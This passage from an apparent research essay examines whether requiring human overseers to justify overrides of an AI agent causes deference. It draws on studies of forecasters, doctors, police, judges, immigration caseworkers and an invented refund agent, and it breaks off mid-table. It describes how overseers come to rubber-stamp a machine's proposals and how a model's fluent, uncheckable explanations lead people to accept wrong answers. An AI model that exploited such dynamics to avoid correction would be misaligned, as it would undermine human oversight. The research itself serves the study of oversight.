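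Results from other professionals are mixed. Liu cites a study by Mussweiler and colleagues in which car experts were less swayed by a suggested price if they had to talk through opposing reasons. An overseer who reads an agent's proposal first is in roughly the same position. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, found much less benefit. They asked Swedish judges whether a witness's conviction for arms trafficking made him less believable in an unrelated assault case. Some of the judges first had to write reasons why it would and reasons why it wouldn't.

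Among 239 professional judges, 21% of those who wrote reasons counted the conviction against him, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Among 372 lay judges, the shares were 38% and 37%. There was little bias to remove, since most judges in every group thought the conviction irrelevant. The comparison may also be uneven, because fewer judges returned the questionnaire when it asked for reasons, and those who did may have been more patient.

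If a "Justify override" box opens after the overseer clicks "reject", the overseer writes a supporting reason after making the choice, and this way of requiring reasons has the least evidence behind it. The retailer could instead put a question above both buttons: "What is the best evidence that the decision you are leaning towards is wrong?" An overseer about to approve the closure would have to look for something like the depot records, and one about to reject it would have to consider the six claims. Some people will still avoid the question. Koriat and colleagues asked 66 people for a reason against their own answer, and had to drop 11 who wrote only or mostly reasons in its favour.

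## Do people depart from a recommendation less often when they must explain it, and do results improve?

People usually depart from a recommendation less often when they must explain why. Forecasters and doctors both departed less often, and police officers in New York made fewer stops once they had to justify each one to a supervisor. Results mostly improved. Kentucky's judges also had to give reasons, but most of them still rejected the recommendation more often than they followed it.

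### Forecasters who had to give a reason

Many companies use software to forecast sales and let a person change the figure. The forecaster's role is close to an overseer's, because both accept or alter a proposal made by software. A change can be justified, for example when the forecast doesn't account for a promotion next month. But Paul Goodwin noted in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) that earlier research had found that forecasters change reliable forecasts unnecessarily and ignore forecasts that would be an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

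Goodwin tested three remedies. In the first, the software's forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it. In the second, the person had to record a reason for any change. In the third, people entered the adjustment they wanted (for example, 50 units more) instead of a new forecast. Requiring an explicit request and requiring a reason both led people to make better use of the software's forecasts and made their own forecasts more accurate. Having people enter an adjustment was less successful.

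*Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) gives some of the figures from an experiment in which 48 participants forecast sales one period ahead.

| | Share of forecasts changed | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| People could change forecasts freely | 85% | 10% |
| People had to pick a reason for each change | 35% | 3.6% |
| Software's forecasts, unchanged | 0% | 2.8% |

Participants picked their reason from a list, so this version is closer to retailer A's menu of codes than to a free-text box. They still cut their changes by more than half. Having to ask for a change also improved accuracy, so much of the benefit may have come from the extra step rather than from thinking of a reason.

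The same review by Armstrong and colleagues covers experiments in which people wrote reasons for and against their own forecasts. This reduced errors by an average of 8% in the two comparisons that measured the size of the effect, compared with 64% for Goodwin's list. The tasks differed, but such a large gap also suggests that Goodwin's participants gained mainly by leaving good forecasts alone.

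Even the people who gave reasons did slightly worse than the software, so by this measure they should have left its forecasts unchanged. But the measure may understate how well they did, because a median reflects the typical forecast and ignores the size of the worst errors. If promotions and other special events were rare, someone could have corrected every forecast that failed to account for one without improving the median.

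*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies, whose staff changed 75% of them on average. At one company, a retailer, staff were really estimating how much stock would prevent shortages, so their changes are hard to score. At the other three, changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

Large changes to forecasts tended to help, while small ones made little difference and sometimes did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers may notice if a large change goes wrong, so forecasters make one only when they have reliable information. Forecasters seemed to make many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. If so, requiring a reason should mostly remove the small changes, since people have the least to gain from them.

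Requiring reasons might do less about overoptimism. More than a third of the upward changes at the three firms went in the wrong direction, and forecasters usually felt they had good grounds for their changes. Fildes and Goodwin observe that people readily find an explanation for every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. They calculate that if the firms had banned only upward changes, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Banning upward changes might therefore have achieved more than requiring a reason for every change, though the researchers thought such a ban would be unrealistic for most companies.

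They still recommend recording reasons. *Against your better judgment?*, their survey of 149 forecasters, suggests making managers justify changes in writing. In the survey, 69% of companies said they already recorded the reason for every change, but none of the four firms the researchers observed did so effectively, so the survey answers are hard to trust.

### Doctors who had to justify an antibiotic

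Viruses cause most colds and chest infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics anyway, partly because they feel patients expect a prescription. In the early 2010s, American researchers designed a prompt to discourage this. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes how it works.

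The prompt appears when a doctor or nurse practitioner orders an antibiotic for a diagnosis that doesn't call for one. It summarises the guideline and provides a box for the clinician to give a reason in their own words. Other clinicians can see the reason in the patient's record. If the clinician leaves the box empty, the record shows "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancels the order, nothing appears in the record.

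With this default text, the software never blocks a treatment. A clinician who is in a hurry or thinks the question is silly can ignore it, but colleagues will see that they gave no reason. An override log could work the same way. The retailer's overseer could halt the agent at once, and the log would show that the reason was missing until somebody added one.

Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no effect of the justification prompt in a small trial. They randomly assigned 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic to different combinations of three measures: the prompt, a list of alternative treatments, and a monthly email comparing each clinician with the colleagues who prescribed least.

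In visits that didn't call for antibiotics, the prescribing rate fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among clinicians who got the justification prompt and from 29.4% to 5.9% among the others. After adjustment for earlier prescribing habits, the odds of an unneeded antibiotic were almost the same with the prompt as without it (odds ratio 0.98).

The pilot is weak evidence that the prompt fails. Its margin of error included both cutting the odds of an unneeded antibiotic by more than half and more than doubling them. All the clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines, knew that researchers were watching their prescribing, and worked in the same clinic, where they could talk about the prompts. By the trial year, only 46 of 889 relevant visits ended with an unneeded antibiotic, which left little room for any of the measures to help.

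The main trial avoided some of these problems by randomly assigning whole practices in separate buildings. It covered 248 clinicians in 47 practices over 18 months, and Meeker, Linder and colleagues reported the results in 2016. In practices with the justification prompt, unneeded prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the prompt accounts for a drop of about 7.0 percentage points. The monthly comparison with colleagues, which didn't require clinicians to give reasons, accounts for a drop of 5.2 points.

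Most of the justification prompt's advantage disappeared in the year after all the interventions ended, according to a 2017 follow-up by Linder, Meeker and colleagues. Unneeded prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had used the prompt and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices, leaving no clear difference. The practices that had received comparisons with colleagues kept more of their improvement. Clinicians who had explained themselves for 18 months had apparently not formed a lasting habit, so an organisation that wants this effect probably has to keep asking for reasons.

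In a later trial, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) used similar ideas to reduce unnecessary tests and treatment for older patients. All 371 clinicians in the 60 clinics took a short course, and half the clinics also got prompts that drew attention to possible harms, described professional norms and made clinicians feel accountable. After 18 months, the clinics with prompts did 8.7 fewer prostate cancer blood tests a year per 100 older men than they would have if they had followed the other clinics' trend. Urine tests without a specific reason fell by 5.5 per 100 women, and overtreatment of diabetes fell by 1.4 per 100 patients.

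The prompts may also have caused some harm. Among patients whose diabetes had been overtreated, very high blood sugar became slightly more common in the clinics with prompts, affecting about one more patient in 200. Some clinicians may have cut treatment for people who still needed it. Because the prompts combined several ideas, the trial can't show how much of either effect came from accountability.

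It is equally hard to tell which part of the antibiotic prompt produced its effect. Persell and colleagues designed it to remind clinicians of the guideline, expose their reasons to colleagues, and make not prescribing the option that takes no effort. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020), a review of 17 studies, classes accountable justification as a change in effort, alongside measures such as moving hand sanitiser to eye level. It concludes that changing the default and showing doctors what their peers do have the most consistent support.

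In one trial from their review, Patel and colleagues (2018) emailed doctors a list of patients who qualified for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. For each patient, the doctor had to choose whether to prescribe one and give a justification. Prescribing rose by 4.1 percentage points compared with usual care, which could have been due to chance. When doctors were also told how their prescribing compared with their colleagues', it rose by 5.8 points, which was statistically significant. With only 32 doctors in each group, the difference between the two results is little evidence that the comparison with colleagues helped.

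Two features of the antibiotic prompt limit what an organisation can learn from it about overseeing agents. The prompt appears after the clinician has made a choice, whereas an AI agent makes its proposal before the overseer has formed a view. Clinicians also saw the prompt rarely. In the pilot, each clinician with the prompt had about 38 visits a year for infections that didn't require antibiotics, and the prompt appeared only if they ordered one. An overseer who rejects ten proposals a day would soon treat the same text box as routine.

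### Police officers who had to hand in their reasons

Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* examines what happened when New York police officers had to start explaining their street stops to supervisors. The law allowed officers to stop and question someone based on specific facts that suggested a crime, and sometimes to search them. Police made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011, and from 2008 to 2012 nearly 90% of stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons.

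Officers already recorded each stop on a form with tick boxes and short fields. The department had also long told them to write the details in their notebooks, but they didn't have to show these notes to anyone after a shift. On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their written account of every stop and give it to a supervisor. Lawyers suing the department over its stops had asked a court for a similar change the day before, so officers had little chance to adjust in advance. This makes it easier to attribute a sudden change in their behaviour to the order.

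Mummolo studied roughly 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, about 3.5% of these stops turned up a weapon, usually a knife. On the day of the order, the share rose by between 1 and 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

The share of stops that found a weapon rose because officers made fewer stops. Estimates suggest that stops for suspected weapons immediately fell by about 31 to 121 a day, while the number that found a weapon did not change noticeably. For example, suppose 35 of 1,000 stops (3.5%) found a weapon under the old practice. If officers then found the same 35 weapons in 700 stops, the share would be 5%, and 300 people would have avoided a pointless stop.

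Weapon stops had also fallen sharply in 2012, perhaps because supervisors had relaxed their demands for high numbers, but the share that found a weapon stayed about the same. Officers seem to have cut good and bad stops alike that year, whereas in March 2013 they cut mainly the bad ones.

Mummolo's interviews with six officers suggest why. Several thought supervisors were now looking for mistakes, and one recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now". Some said they now avoided a stop unless they saw something highly incriminating. Finding an illegal gun remained one of the most prestigious things an officer could do, so officers still had a strong motive to make stops that looked promising. Six officers are a small sample, and they didn't all agree about the effect of the order.

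Officers already had a duty to write things down before March 2013, although the lawyers in the court case said that audits had found many of them neglecting their notebooks. The biggest change was in who read what they wrote. This raises doubts about retailer A's log, which no one reads regularly.

Mummolo also checked whether officers had manipulated the records. An officer who found no weapon could have listed a different suspected crime, which would have made weapon stops look more successful. Stops for other crimes would then have increased or become less likely to turn up a weapon, but neither happened. Persell and colleagues made a similar check in their pilot. Clinicians could have avoided criticism by recording a diagnosis that justified an antibiotic, but there was no sign that they did. The retailer should check for similar avoidance. If the text box opens only when an overseer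 clicks "reject", the overseer can avoid it by editing the closure into a one-day hold.

It is harder to be sure that officers recorded every stop. If some stopped people, found nothing and filed no form, the figures would look much the same. Mummolo thinks biased reporting is very unlikely to explain the result.

The benefits may not have reached everyone equally. There is modest evidence that the share of successful stops rose more in neighbourhoods with more white residents, and no evidence that the order closed existing racial gaps. Murders did not rise noticeably in the weeks after the order. The number of weapons found fell to a low level over the next few years. The city also lost the court case and changed its mayor and police commissioner, which could also explain the fall, but Mummolo can't rule out that the order contributed.

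No machine had recommended leaving these people alone, so the officers weren't overriding anything. The comparison with an overseer is still useful because both decide whether to intervene, and here only intervening required an explanation. In terms of the loss formula, mistaken interventions fell while correct ones held steady, at least at first.

### Judges who went on departing

Kentucky's 2011 bail law looks like a stronger version of the same idea. It required judges to consider a risk score like the one in Angelova and colleagues' bail study, and it made release without having to put up money the default for anyone with a low or moderate score. Judges could override this default but had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*.

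Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the law changed little. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below 63% within a couple of years. If judges had always followed the default, the share would have risen to 100%.

The median judge followed the default, release without requiring money, for only 37% of these defendants. Others also went free because they could pay. Some judges followed the default more than 70% of the time and others almost never did, although all had the same duty to give reasons.

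Judges had little cause to worry about the quality of those reasons. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. A defendant who stayed in jail might have read the judge's reason, but could not affect the judge's career the way a supervisor could affect a police officer's.

Judges also faced pressure to override recommendations to release defendants. Kentucky elects its judges, and Stevenson and Doleac note that people commonly believe voters will punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge jails a harmless person. A judge who feared bad publicity could avoid that risk by requiring money bail and giving a reason that nobody would check.

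New Jersey, where judges have a similar duty to explain, offers a rough comparison. Its jail population fell dramatically after its reform. Stevenson and Doleac note that the governor appoints New Jersey's judges, and that both governors in office during the reform supported it. The state changed much else about bail at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who appoints the judges, but it does suggest that the Kentucky result was not inevitable.

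Kentucky's law may also have had more effect than the release figures suggest. Judges saw risk scores both before and after June 2011, but they received recommendations only afterwards, and only for defendants with low or moderate scores. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared these defendants with high-risk ones and found that judges became 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to release them without requiring money, an increase of about half. The overall release rate could still barely change, because some of those people would previously have paid to get out.

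Albright thinks that following the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime, because they could share it with the legislature that wrote the recommendation. But the law introduced the recommendation and the duty to explain departures together, so some of the effect that Albright measures could come from that duty.

Requiring judges to give a reason evidently did not prevent racial disparities in how they departed from the recommendation. The Intercept cites a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require money bail when the defendant was Black. Albright finds that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less.

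### Why the requirement worked in some places

The rules differed most in who would see the explanation.

| | What a person had to provide | Who would see it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin's forecasters | A reason from a list | The experimenter | They changed 35% of forecasts instead of 85% |
| Clinicians in the main antibiotic trial | A reason in their own words, or a note that they gave none | Other clinicians | Unneeded prescribing fell 7.0 points more than in control practices |
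| New York police | A written account of every stop | A supervisor, after each shift | Weapon stops fell at once, but weapons found did not |
| Kentucky judges | A reason for rejecting the default | Nobody who oversaw their use of the scores | Release rose from 63% to 67%, then fell back |

An audience can't be the whole explanation, because Goodwin's forecasters had no audience except the experimenter and still changed far fewer forecasts. A simple way to account for all four cases is to compare the personal benefit of departing from a recommendation, *b*, with the burden of explaining the departure, *c*. Someone who departs only when *b* is greater than *c* will give up the departures where *b* is small and keep the rest.

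Forecasters who tweak a figure out of habit gain almost nothing by it, so having to choose a reason from a list is enough to stop them. Clinicians have more to gain, since a prescription may satisfy the patient and end the visit, but they also risk looking careless to colleagues. For an elected judge, the gain may include keeping the job, and the judge only had to give a reason that no one would check.

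Whether results improve depends on which departures people give up. The large adjustments that Fildes and Goodwin studied suggest that forecasters most want to make a change when they have good information, so a small burden mainly removes worthless changes. In Kentucky, judges may have most wanted to depart when a release would look bad in the news, which has much less to do with whether the defendant is dangerous. If so, a greater burden would have removed useful departures, or at least would not have reliably removed the bad ones.

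The police study complicates this, because a stop is harder to explain when the grounds for it are weak. An officer who saw the outline of a gun can explain the stop in a sentence, while one who acted on a vague feeling has to write something that a supervisor might question. If every explanation took the same effort, the requirement would have much the same effect as an extra button to press. The difference in effort could explain why the 2013 order improved the quality of stops when the earlier fall in numbers had not. It would also give written reasons an advantage over Goodwin's simple request to change the forecast, but only if somebody reads them and can tell a good reason from a poor one.

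The safe choice for a Kentucky judge was to reject the recommendation and keep the defendant in jail, but the safe choice for the retailer's overseer is to accept the agent's proposed closure, because an override has the overseer's name on it. Fear of blame and the effort of explaining would therefore both discourage overrides.

The Kentucky judges ignored a weak rule because they had a stronger motive to depart from the recommendation, so their behaviour is poor evidence that other overseers would ignore a duty to explain. An overseer with no such motive might override much less often under an equally weak rule, as Goodwin's forecasters did. If overrides fall after an organisation introduces a menu of reasons, its overseers aren't necessarily thinking harder.

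### When the recommendation is usually right

The forecasting and antibiotic studies both tested good recommendations. Goodwin's software forecast more accurately than even the people who had to give reasons, and the antibiotic guideline is right for nearly everyone with an ordinary cold. Almost anything that discouraged people from departing from these recommendations would therefore have improved the results, even a slow computer.

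Whether fewer overrides improve results depends on how many of the dropped overrides would have been correct. Suppose a new rule leads the retailer's overseers to make 100 fewer overrides a month. If 80 of those would have been mistaken and 20 correct, the retailer gains 80 right decisions and loses 20, a net gain of 60. But if the agent handles a certain kind of case badly, such as disputed signatures, and 70 of the 100 would have been correct, the retailer gains 30 right decisions and loses 70, a net loss of 40. These totals count all mistakes equally, though mistakes are rarely equally serious.

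Neither the forecasting experiment nor the main antibiotic trial can show whether having to give reasons makes people better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. To test this, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and count how many people still reject them. The New York figures come closest, because the number of weapons found gives some idea of whether officers gave up good stops as well as bad ones. But nobody knows how many people with weapons avoided a stop that officers would have made a week earlier.

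The designers of the antibiotic prompt took some precautions against bad advice. They switched it off for patients with conditions such as chronic lung disease, heart failure or cirrhosis, because the guideline was less likely to apply to them. The pilot also included a check for patients who had needed an antibiotic but not received one. If a patient who hadn't received an antibiotic came back within 30 days with signs of a bacterial infection, a doctor reviewed the record to judge whether an antibiotic might have helped at the first visit. The doctor didn't know which prompts the clinician had seen.

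The retailer could copy both precautions. It could ask for reasons only in the kinds of case where tests show the agent is reliable, such as parcels with a complete delivery record, and let overseers reject a proposal about a disputed signature with one click. It could also have someone review a sample of the accounts that overseers agreed to close, without telling the reviewer which overseers had to give reasons for overriding the agent.

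## Does a one-sided rule make overseers accept the machine's mistakes?

A one-sided rule gives overseers two motives to accept a proposal they doubt. Accepting is less work, and they can share the blame if the proposal goes wrong. Experiments support parts of this argument, but no study appears to have compared how many errors overseers miss with and without such a rule. Some people who work under one still override often.

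### Why accepting becomes the easy choice

Suppose the retailer's agent proposes closing an account and the overseer suspects this is a mistake. The overseer can approve the closure with one click, but rejecting it opens a text box where they must explain a doubt that may be little more than a feeling about the delivery addresses. The log then holds a signed reason that a manager can reread if the customer turns out to be a cheat. If the overseer approves and the customer was honest, the log shows only that the agent recommended closure and a person agreed.

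A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Let *p* be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the proposal is wrong. Accepting a wrong proposal brings the overseer trouble *A*, overriding a right one brings trouble *O*, and writing a reason costs *w*. Trouble includes a bad conscience as well as a manager's complaints. An overseer who wants as little of it as possible overrides when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*O* + *w*, which is the same as

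*p* > (*O* + *w*) / (*A* + *O*)

The right-hand side is how sure the overseer must be that the agent is wrong before overriding it.

| Invented situation | *A* | *O* | *w* | How sure the overseer must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no writing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, overrides need a reason | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
| The agent absorbs half the blame for acceptances, no writing | 5 | 10 | 0 | 67% |
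| The same, and overrides need a reason | 5 | 10 | 1 | 73% |
| The same, and the signed reason adds to the blame | 5 | 12 | 1 | 76% |

With these figures, the shared blame matters more than the effort of typing. If that were true of the retailer, removing the text box would leave most of the deference in place. A two-sided rule would reduce deference more. The effort of writing would apply to both choices and cancel out, and if signing an acceptance also brought *A* back up to 10, the overseer would need to be only 55% sure.

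The rule removes the overrides that overseers were least sure about. If overseers are 60% sure that the agent is wrong, and they have judged the odds correctly, most of those overrides would have been right. If they are overconfident, as most of the bail judges and used-car buyers seem to have been, fewer than half may have been right, in which case the retailer is better off without them.

The rule could also discourage overseers from checking. At first, an overseer may see only a 10% chance that a closure is wrong. Opening the courier records is worthwhile only if they might change the decision, and they are less likely to change it when an override requires more certainty. An overseer who doesn't open the records has no doubt to suppress, and so may believe that the rule made no difference.

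### Who gets the blame

Under the model's assumptions, people blame an overseer less for a mistake the machine also made. Researchers have tested this by asking members of the public to judge medical lawsuits as if they were jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who received an AI's advice on a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

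When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice in favor of standard care gave the doctor no similar protection. The doctor was therefore safest when following AI advice that matched standard care.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), about 1,300 people read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied what they told participants about an AI that had examined the same scan.

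| What participants heard | Sided with the patient (brain bleed) | Sided with the patient (lung cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned how often its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

A radiologist who had dismissed a correct warning was in much more legal danger than one who had worked alone. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave little protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. In terms of the model, the AI seems to have raised *O* more than it lowered *A*. But every radiologist in the study had missed something, so the study can't show how jurors treat a radiologist who follows a false alarm and puts a healthy patient through surgery.

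Knowing the AI's error rate removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case but had less effect in the cancer case. The retailer's managers also judge mistaken overrides in hindsight. If they know the agent is wrong about a third of disputed signatures, rejecting its advice on one looks much more reasonable.

People sometimes blame the overseer even when the machine shares the fault. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents in which the human operator took most of the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having little control over it. The Detroit police chief similarly blamed his investigators for a false face-recognition match. An overseer who expects to be blamed whether they agree with the agent or override it has less to gain from agreeing. The retailer could find out what its staff expect by asking them what happened to the last colleague who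 approved a bad closure.

Accountability can also make people stick with what is already in place. In *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims* (1994), Tetlock and Boettger had participants act as regulators of a drug that would help many patients but seriously harm a few. Participants were more willing to keep such a drug on the market than to approve a new one, and the gap was wider among those who expected to have to justify their decision. Accountable participants were also more inclined to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else.

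Whether this effect favours the agent depends on when the agent acts. If it asks before closing an account, the open account is the status quo and closing it is the change that would harm someone, so a nervous overseer might reject it. If the agent closes the account first and the overseer reviews the decision afterwards, the closed account is the status quo. Reopening it then feels like the risky step, because the customer might cheat the company. A one-sided rule should therefore produce more deference when overseers review actions afterwards than when they approve them in advance.

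### The Home Office's immigration tool

Some British immigration caseworkers work under a one-sided rule. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case staff should handle next and what action to consider. It applies fixed rules that include or exclude people with certain characteristics, then ranks the results by priority. Unlike an AI agent, it doesn't learn from data or carry out tasks, but caseworkers can accept or reject its recommendations, as an agent's overseer can.

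The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training documents after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from "rubberstamping" recommendations when that is so much less work.

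The explanation requirement fits the model directly, but the longer window for changing a rejection is harder to interpret. It gives the caseworker more time to correct a mistaken rejection, which makes rejecting less risky and could encourage it. It is plainly worse for the migrant, because a caseworker who has second thoughts about an acceptance has less time to withdraw it.

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection and freedom-of-information law, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff "are encouraged to reject" any they find inappropriate, and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). The ministry also said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant.

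These statements contradict Privacy International less than they seem to. A caseworker with no target for rejections may still have a target for cases cleared, and explaining a rejection takes time they could spend clearing cases. Rejecting a recommendation can also be slower than accepting it even where staff are encouraged to reject bad ones.

Another part of the Home Office's answer does weaken the complaint. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system. Accepting therefore creates more work later, while a rejection may need nothing further once the caseworker has explained it. Entering the action also gives staff another chance to notice a mistake. Whether accepting takes less effort overall depends on how long each step takes and whether the same person does both.

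The two sides also disagree about what the recommendations cover. Privacy International found references in the training materials to deportations, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens settled in the UK. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool doesn't recommend whether to grant or refuse an application or bail, and only helps to decide which case to progress. The ICO accepted this, and also that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. But the ICO was deciding whether the ministry could keep parts of the documents secret, not whether caseworkers exercise independent judgement.

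Privacy International raised that second question with the regulator on 18 August 2025. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* covers IPIC and a tool that helps decide whether people on immigration bail must keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The group argues that "design nudges" and unclear guidance lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It says that in some cases the human review may be so limited that the law should treat the decision as fully automated.

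Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* describes a 94-page request for the regulator to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with either tool. The Home Office used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days in 2023. Privacy International estimates that the two tools have probably produced recommendations about tens of thousands of people.

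As of December 2026, the ICO doesn't appear to have published a decision on the complaint. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, lists IPIC among the tools the UK is trying out or using. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action, so a long wait may not reveal much about the strength of the IPIC complaint.

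The ICO has been revising its guidance on human involvement in automated decisions. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the updated guidance requires the person to have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanied the draft guidance, mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

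A one-sided rule doesn't automatically fail this test, since a caseworker who must write a sentence to reject a recommendation can still reject it. The rule would become a problem if writing the sentence put caseworkers off so much that they had no real power to reject recommendations. To show that, Privacy International or the ICO would need figures on how often caseworkers reject recommendations and how many of the accepted ones were wrong. The Home Office says it checks a random sample of data for each business rule every year, but those checks can't show whether caseworkers catch the rules' mistakes.

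There is reason to expect some mistakes, since Privacy International points to thousands of past cases in which Home Office records carried the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the ministry over Helios, a separate system for border checks. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) describes how the ministry launched Helios without a dedicated way to report inaccurate records. Over ten days in October 2024, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make corrections. Other staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. This obstacle is more basic than having to type a reason, but it too made disagreeing with the computer harder than agreeing with it.

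### Low override rates in Poland, higher ones in Pittsburgh

From 2014 until 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A clerk asked each person a set of questions, the software calculated a profile, and the clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that clerks changed fewer than one in 100 profiles.

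That looks like deference, but its severity depends on how often the software was wrong. If a share *e* of the profiles were wrong and clerks changed a share *r*, they missed at least 1 − *r*/*e* of the errors, even if every change was correct. With *r* at 1% and *e* at 10%, they missed at least nine in ten wrong profiles. If only 1% of profiles were wrong, they could have caught them all. The ministry would have learned far more from auditing a few hundred unchanged profiles than it did from the override rate.

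The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of having to justify a change. Accounts of the system mention clerks' lack of time, fear of their supervisors and belief that the computer was objective, and any of these could keep overrides rare even if no written reason were required. Clerks could also have influenced the profile earlier by recording an answer differently, which wouldn't show up in a count of changed profiles.

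By contrast, staff at the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, disagreed with the algorithm's risk score about a third of the time, the Associated Press reported in 2022. Not every disagreement was a formal override, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff did override many wrong scores, even though they needed a written reason and a supervisor's approval. They did so despite a strong motive to defer, since screening out a call about a child who later comes to harm is a frightening mistake.

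Hotline staff had heard the caller and could look up a family's records, so they had their own grounds for an opinion, and their supervisor would understand those grounds. The Polish clerks may have lacked these advantages. Kentucky's judges, who departed from the recommendation more often than they followed it, had a strong motive of their own for doing so. A one-sided rule seems most likely to produce deference when overseers have no independent information and nothing to gain from disagreeing. An overseer who sees only the agent's five-line summary is more like the Polish clerks than the hotline staff.

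None of these cases has a comparison group. Allegheny's staff might have overridden even more scores without the extra paperwork, and Poland's clerks might have changed just as few profiles if it had taken only a single click.

### When the agent writes the better argument

A language model adds a further imbalance because it can produce a page of reasons in seconds, while the overseer has to write their own. If the refund agent writes three tidy paragraphs about suspicious timing and repeated claims, the overseer's "I think the courier is losing them" may look weak in comparison, even when it is right.

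*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants answered questions with help from a language model whose answers were sometimes wrong. Participants relied more on the model when its answer came with an explanation, whether or not the answer was correct, so they rejected fewer of its wrong answers.

People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources they could check or when its explanation contradicted itself, which gave them something to question. A well-written, consistent explanation without sources is probably the worst kind for an overseer to receive, and better models will presumably contradict themselves less often.

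Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reported a similar problem in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness -- Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Eighty people checked factual claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those given explanations were faster than those using search and about as accurate overall, but tended to believe the explanations even when they were wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but people still did no better than with a search engine.

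Neither experiment made people write a reason for disagreeing, so neither tests an override screen that combines this requirement with the agent's explanation. The explanation could make the reason easier to write if it contains a claim the overseer can disprove. If the agent writes "all six parcels show as delivered", the overseer can check the courier records and, if the claim is wrong, justify the override in one sentence. That isn't possible with an explanation like "the overall pattern is inconsistent with genuine loss", which contains no specific fact to check.

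Fluent explanations could also weaken a two-sided rule. Rejecting would still take more work than accepting, because an overseer can justify an acceptance by pasting in the agent's explanation but has to write the reasons for a rejection from scratch. The retailer could reduce this difference by asking for a fact that isn't in the agent's explanation, or by hiding the explanation until the overseer has looked at the order and courier records.

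### An experiment that could settle the question

A researcher could isolate the effect of the rule by randomly assigning overseers of the same agent to different versions of the approval screen and planting proposals known to be wrong. With five groups, the researcher could tell most of the explanations apart.

| Group | To accept | To override |
|---|---|---|
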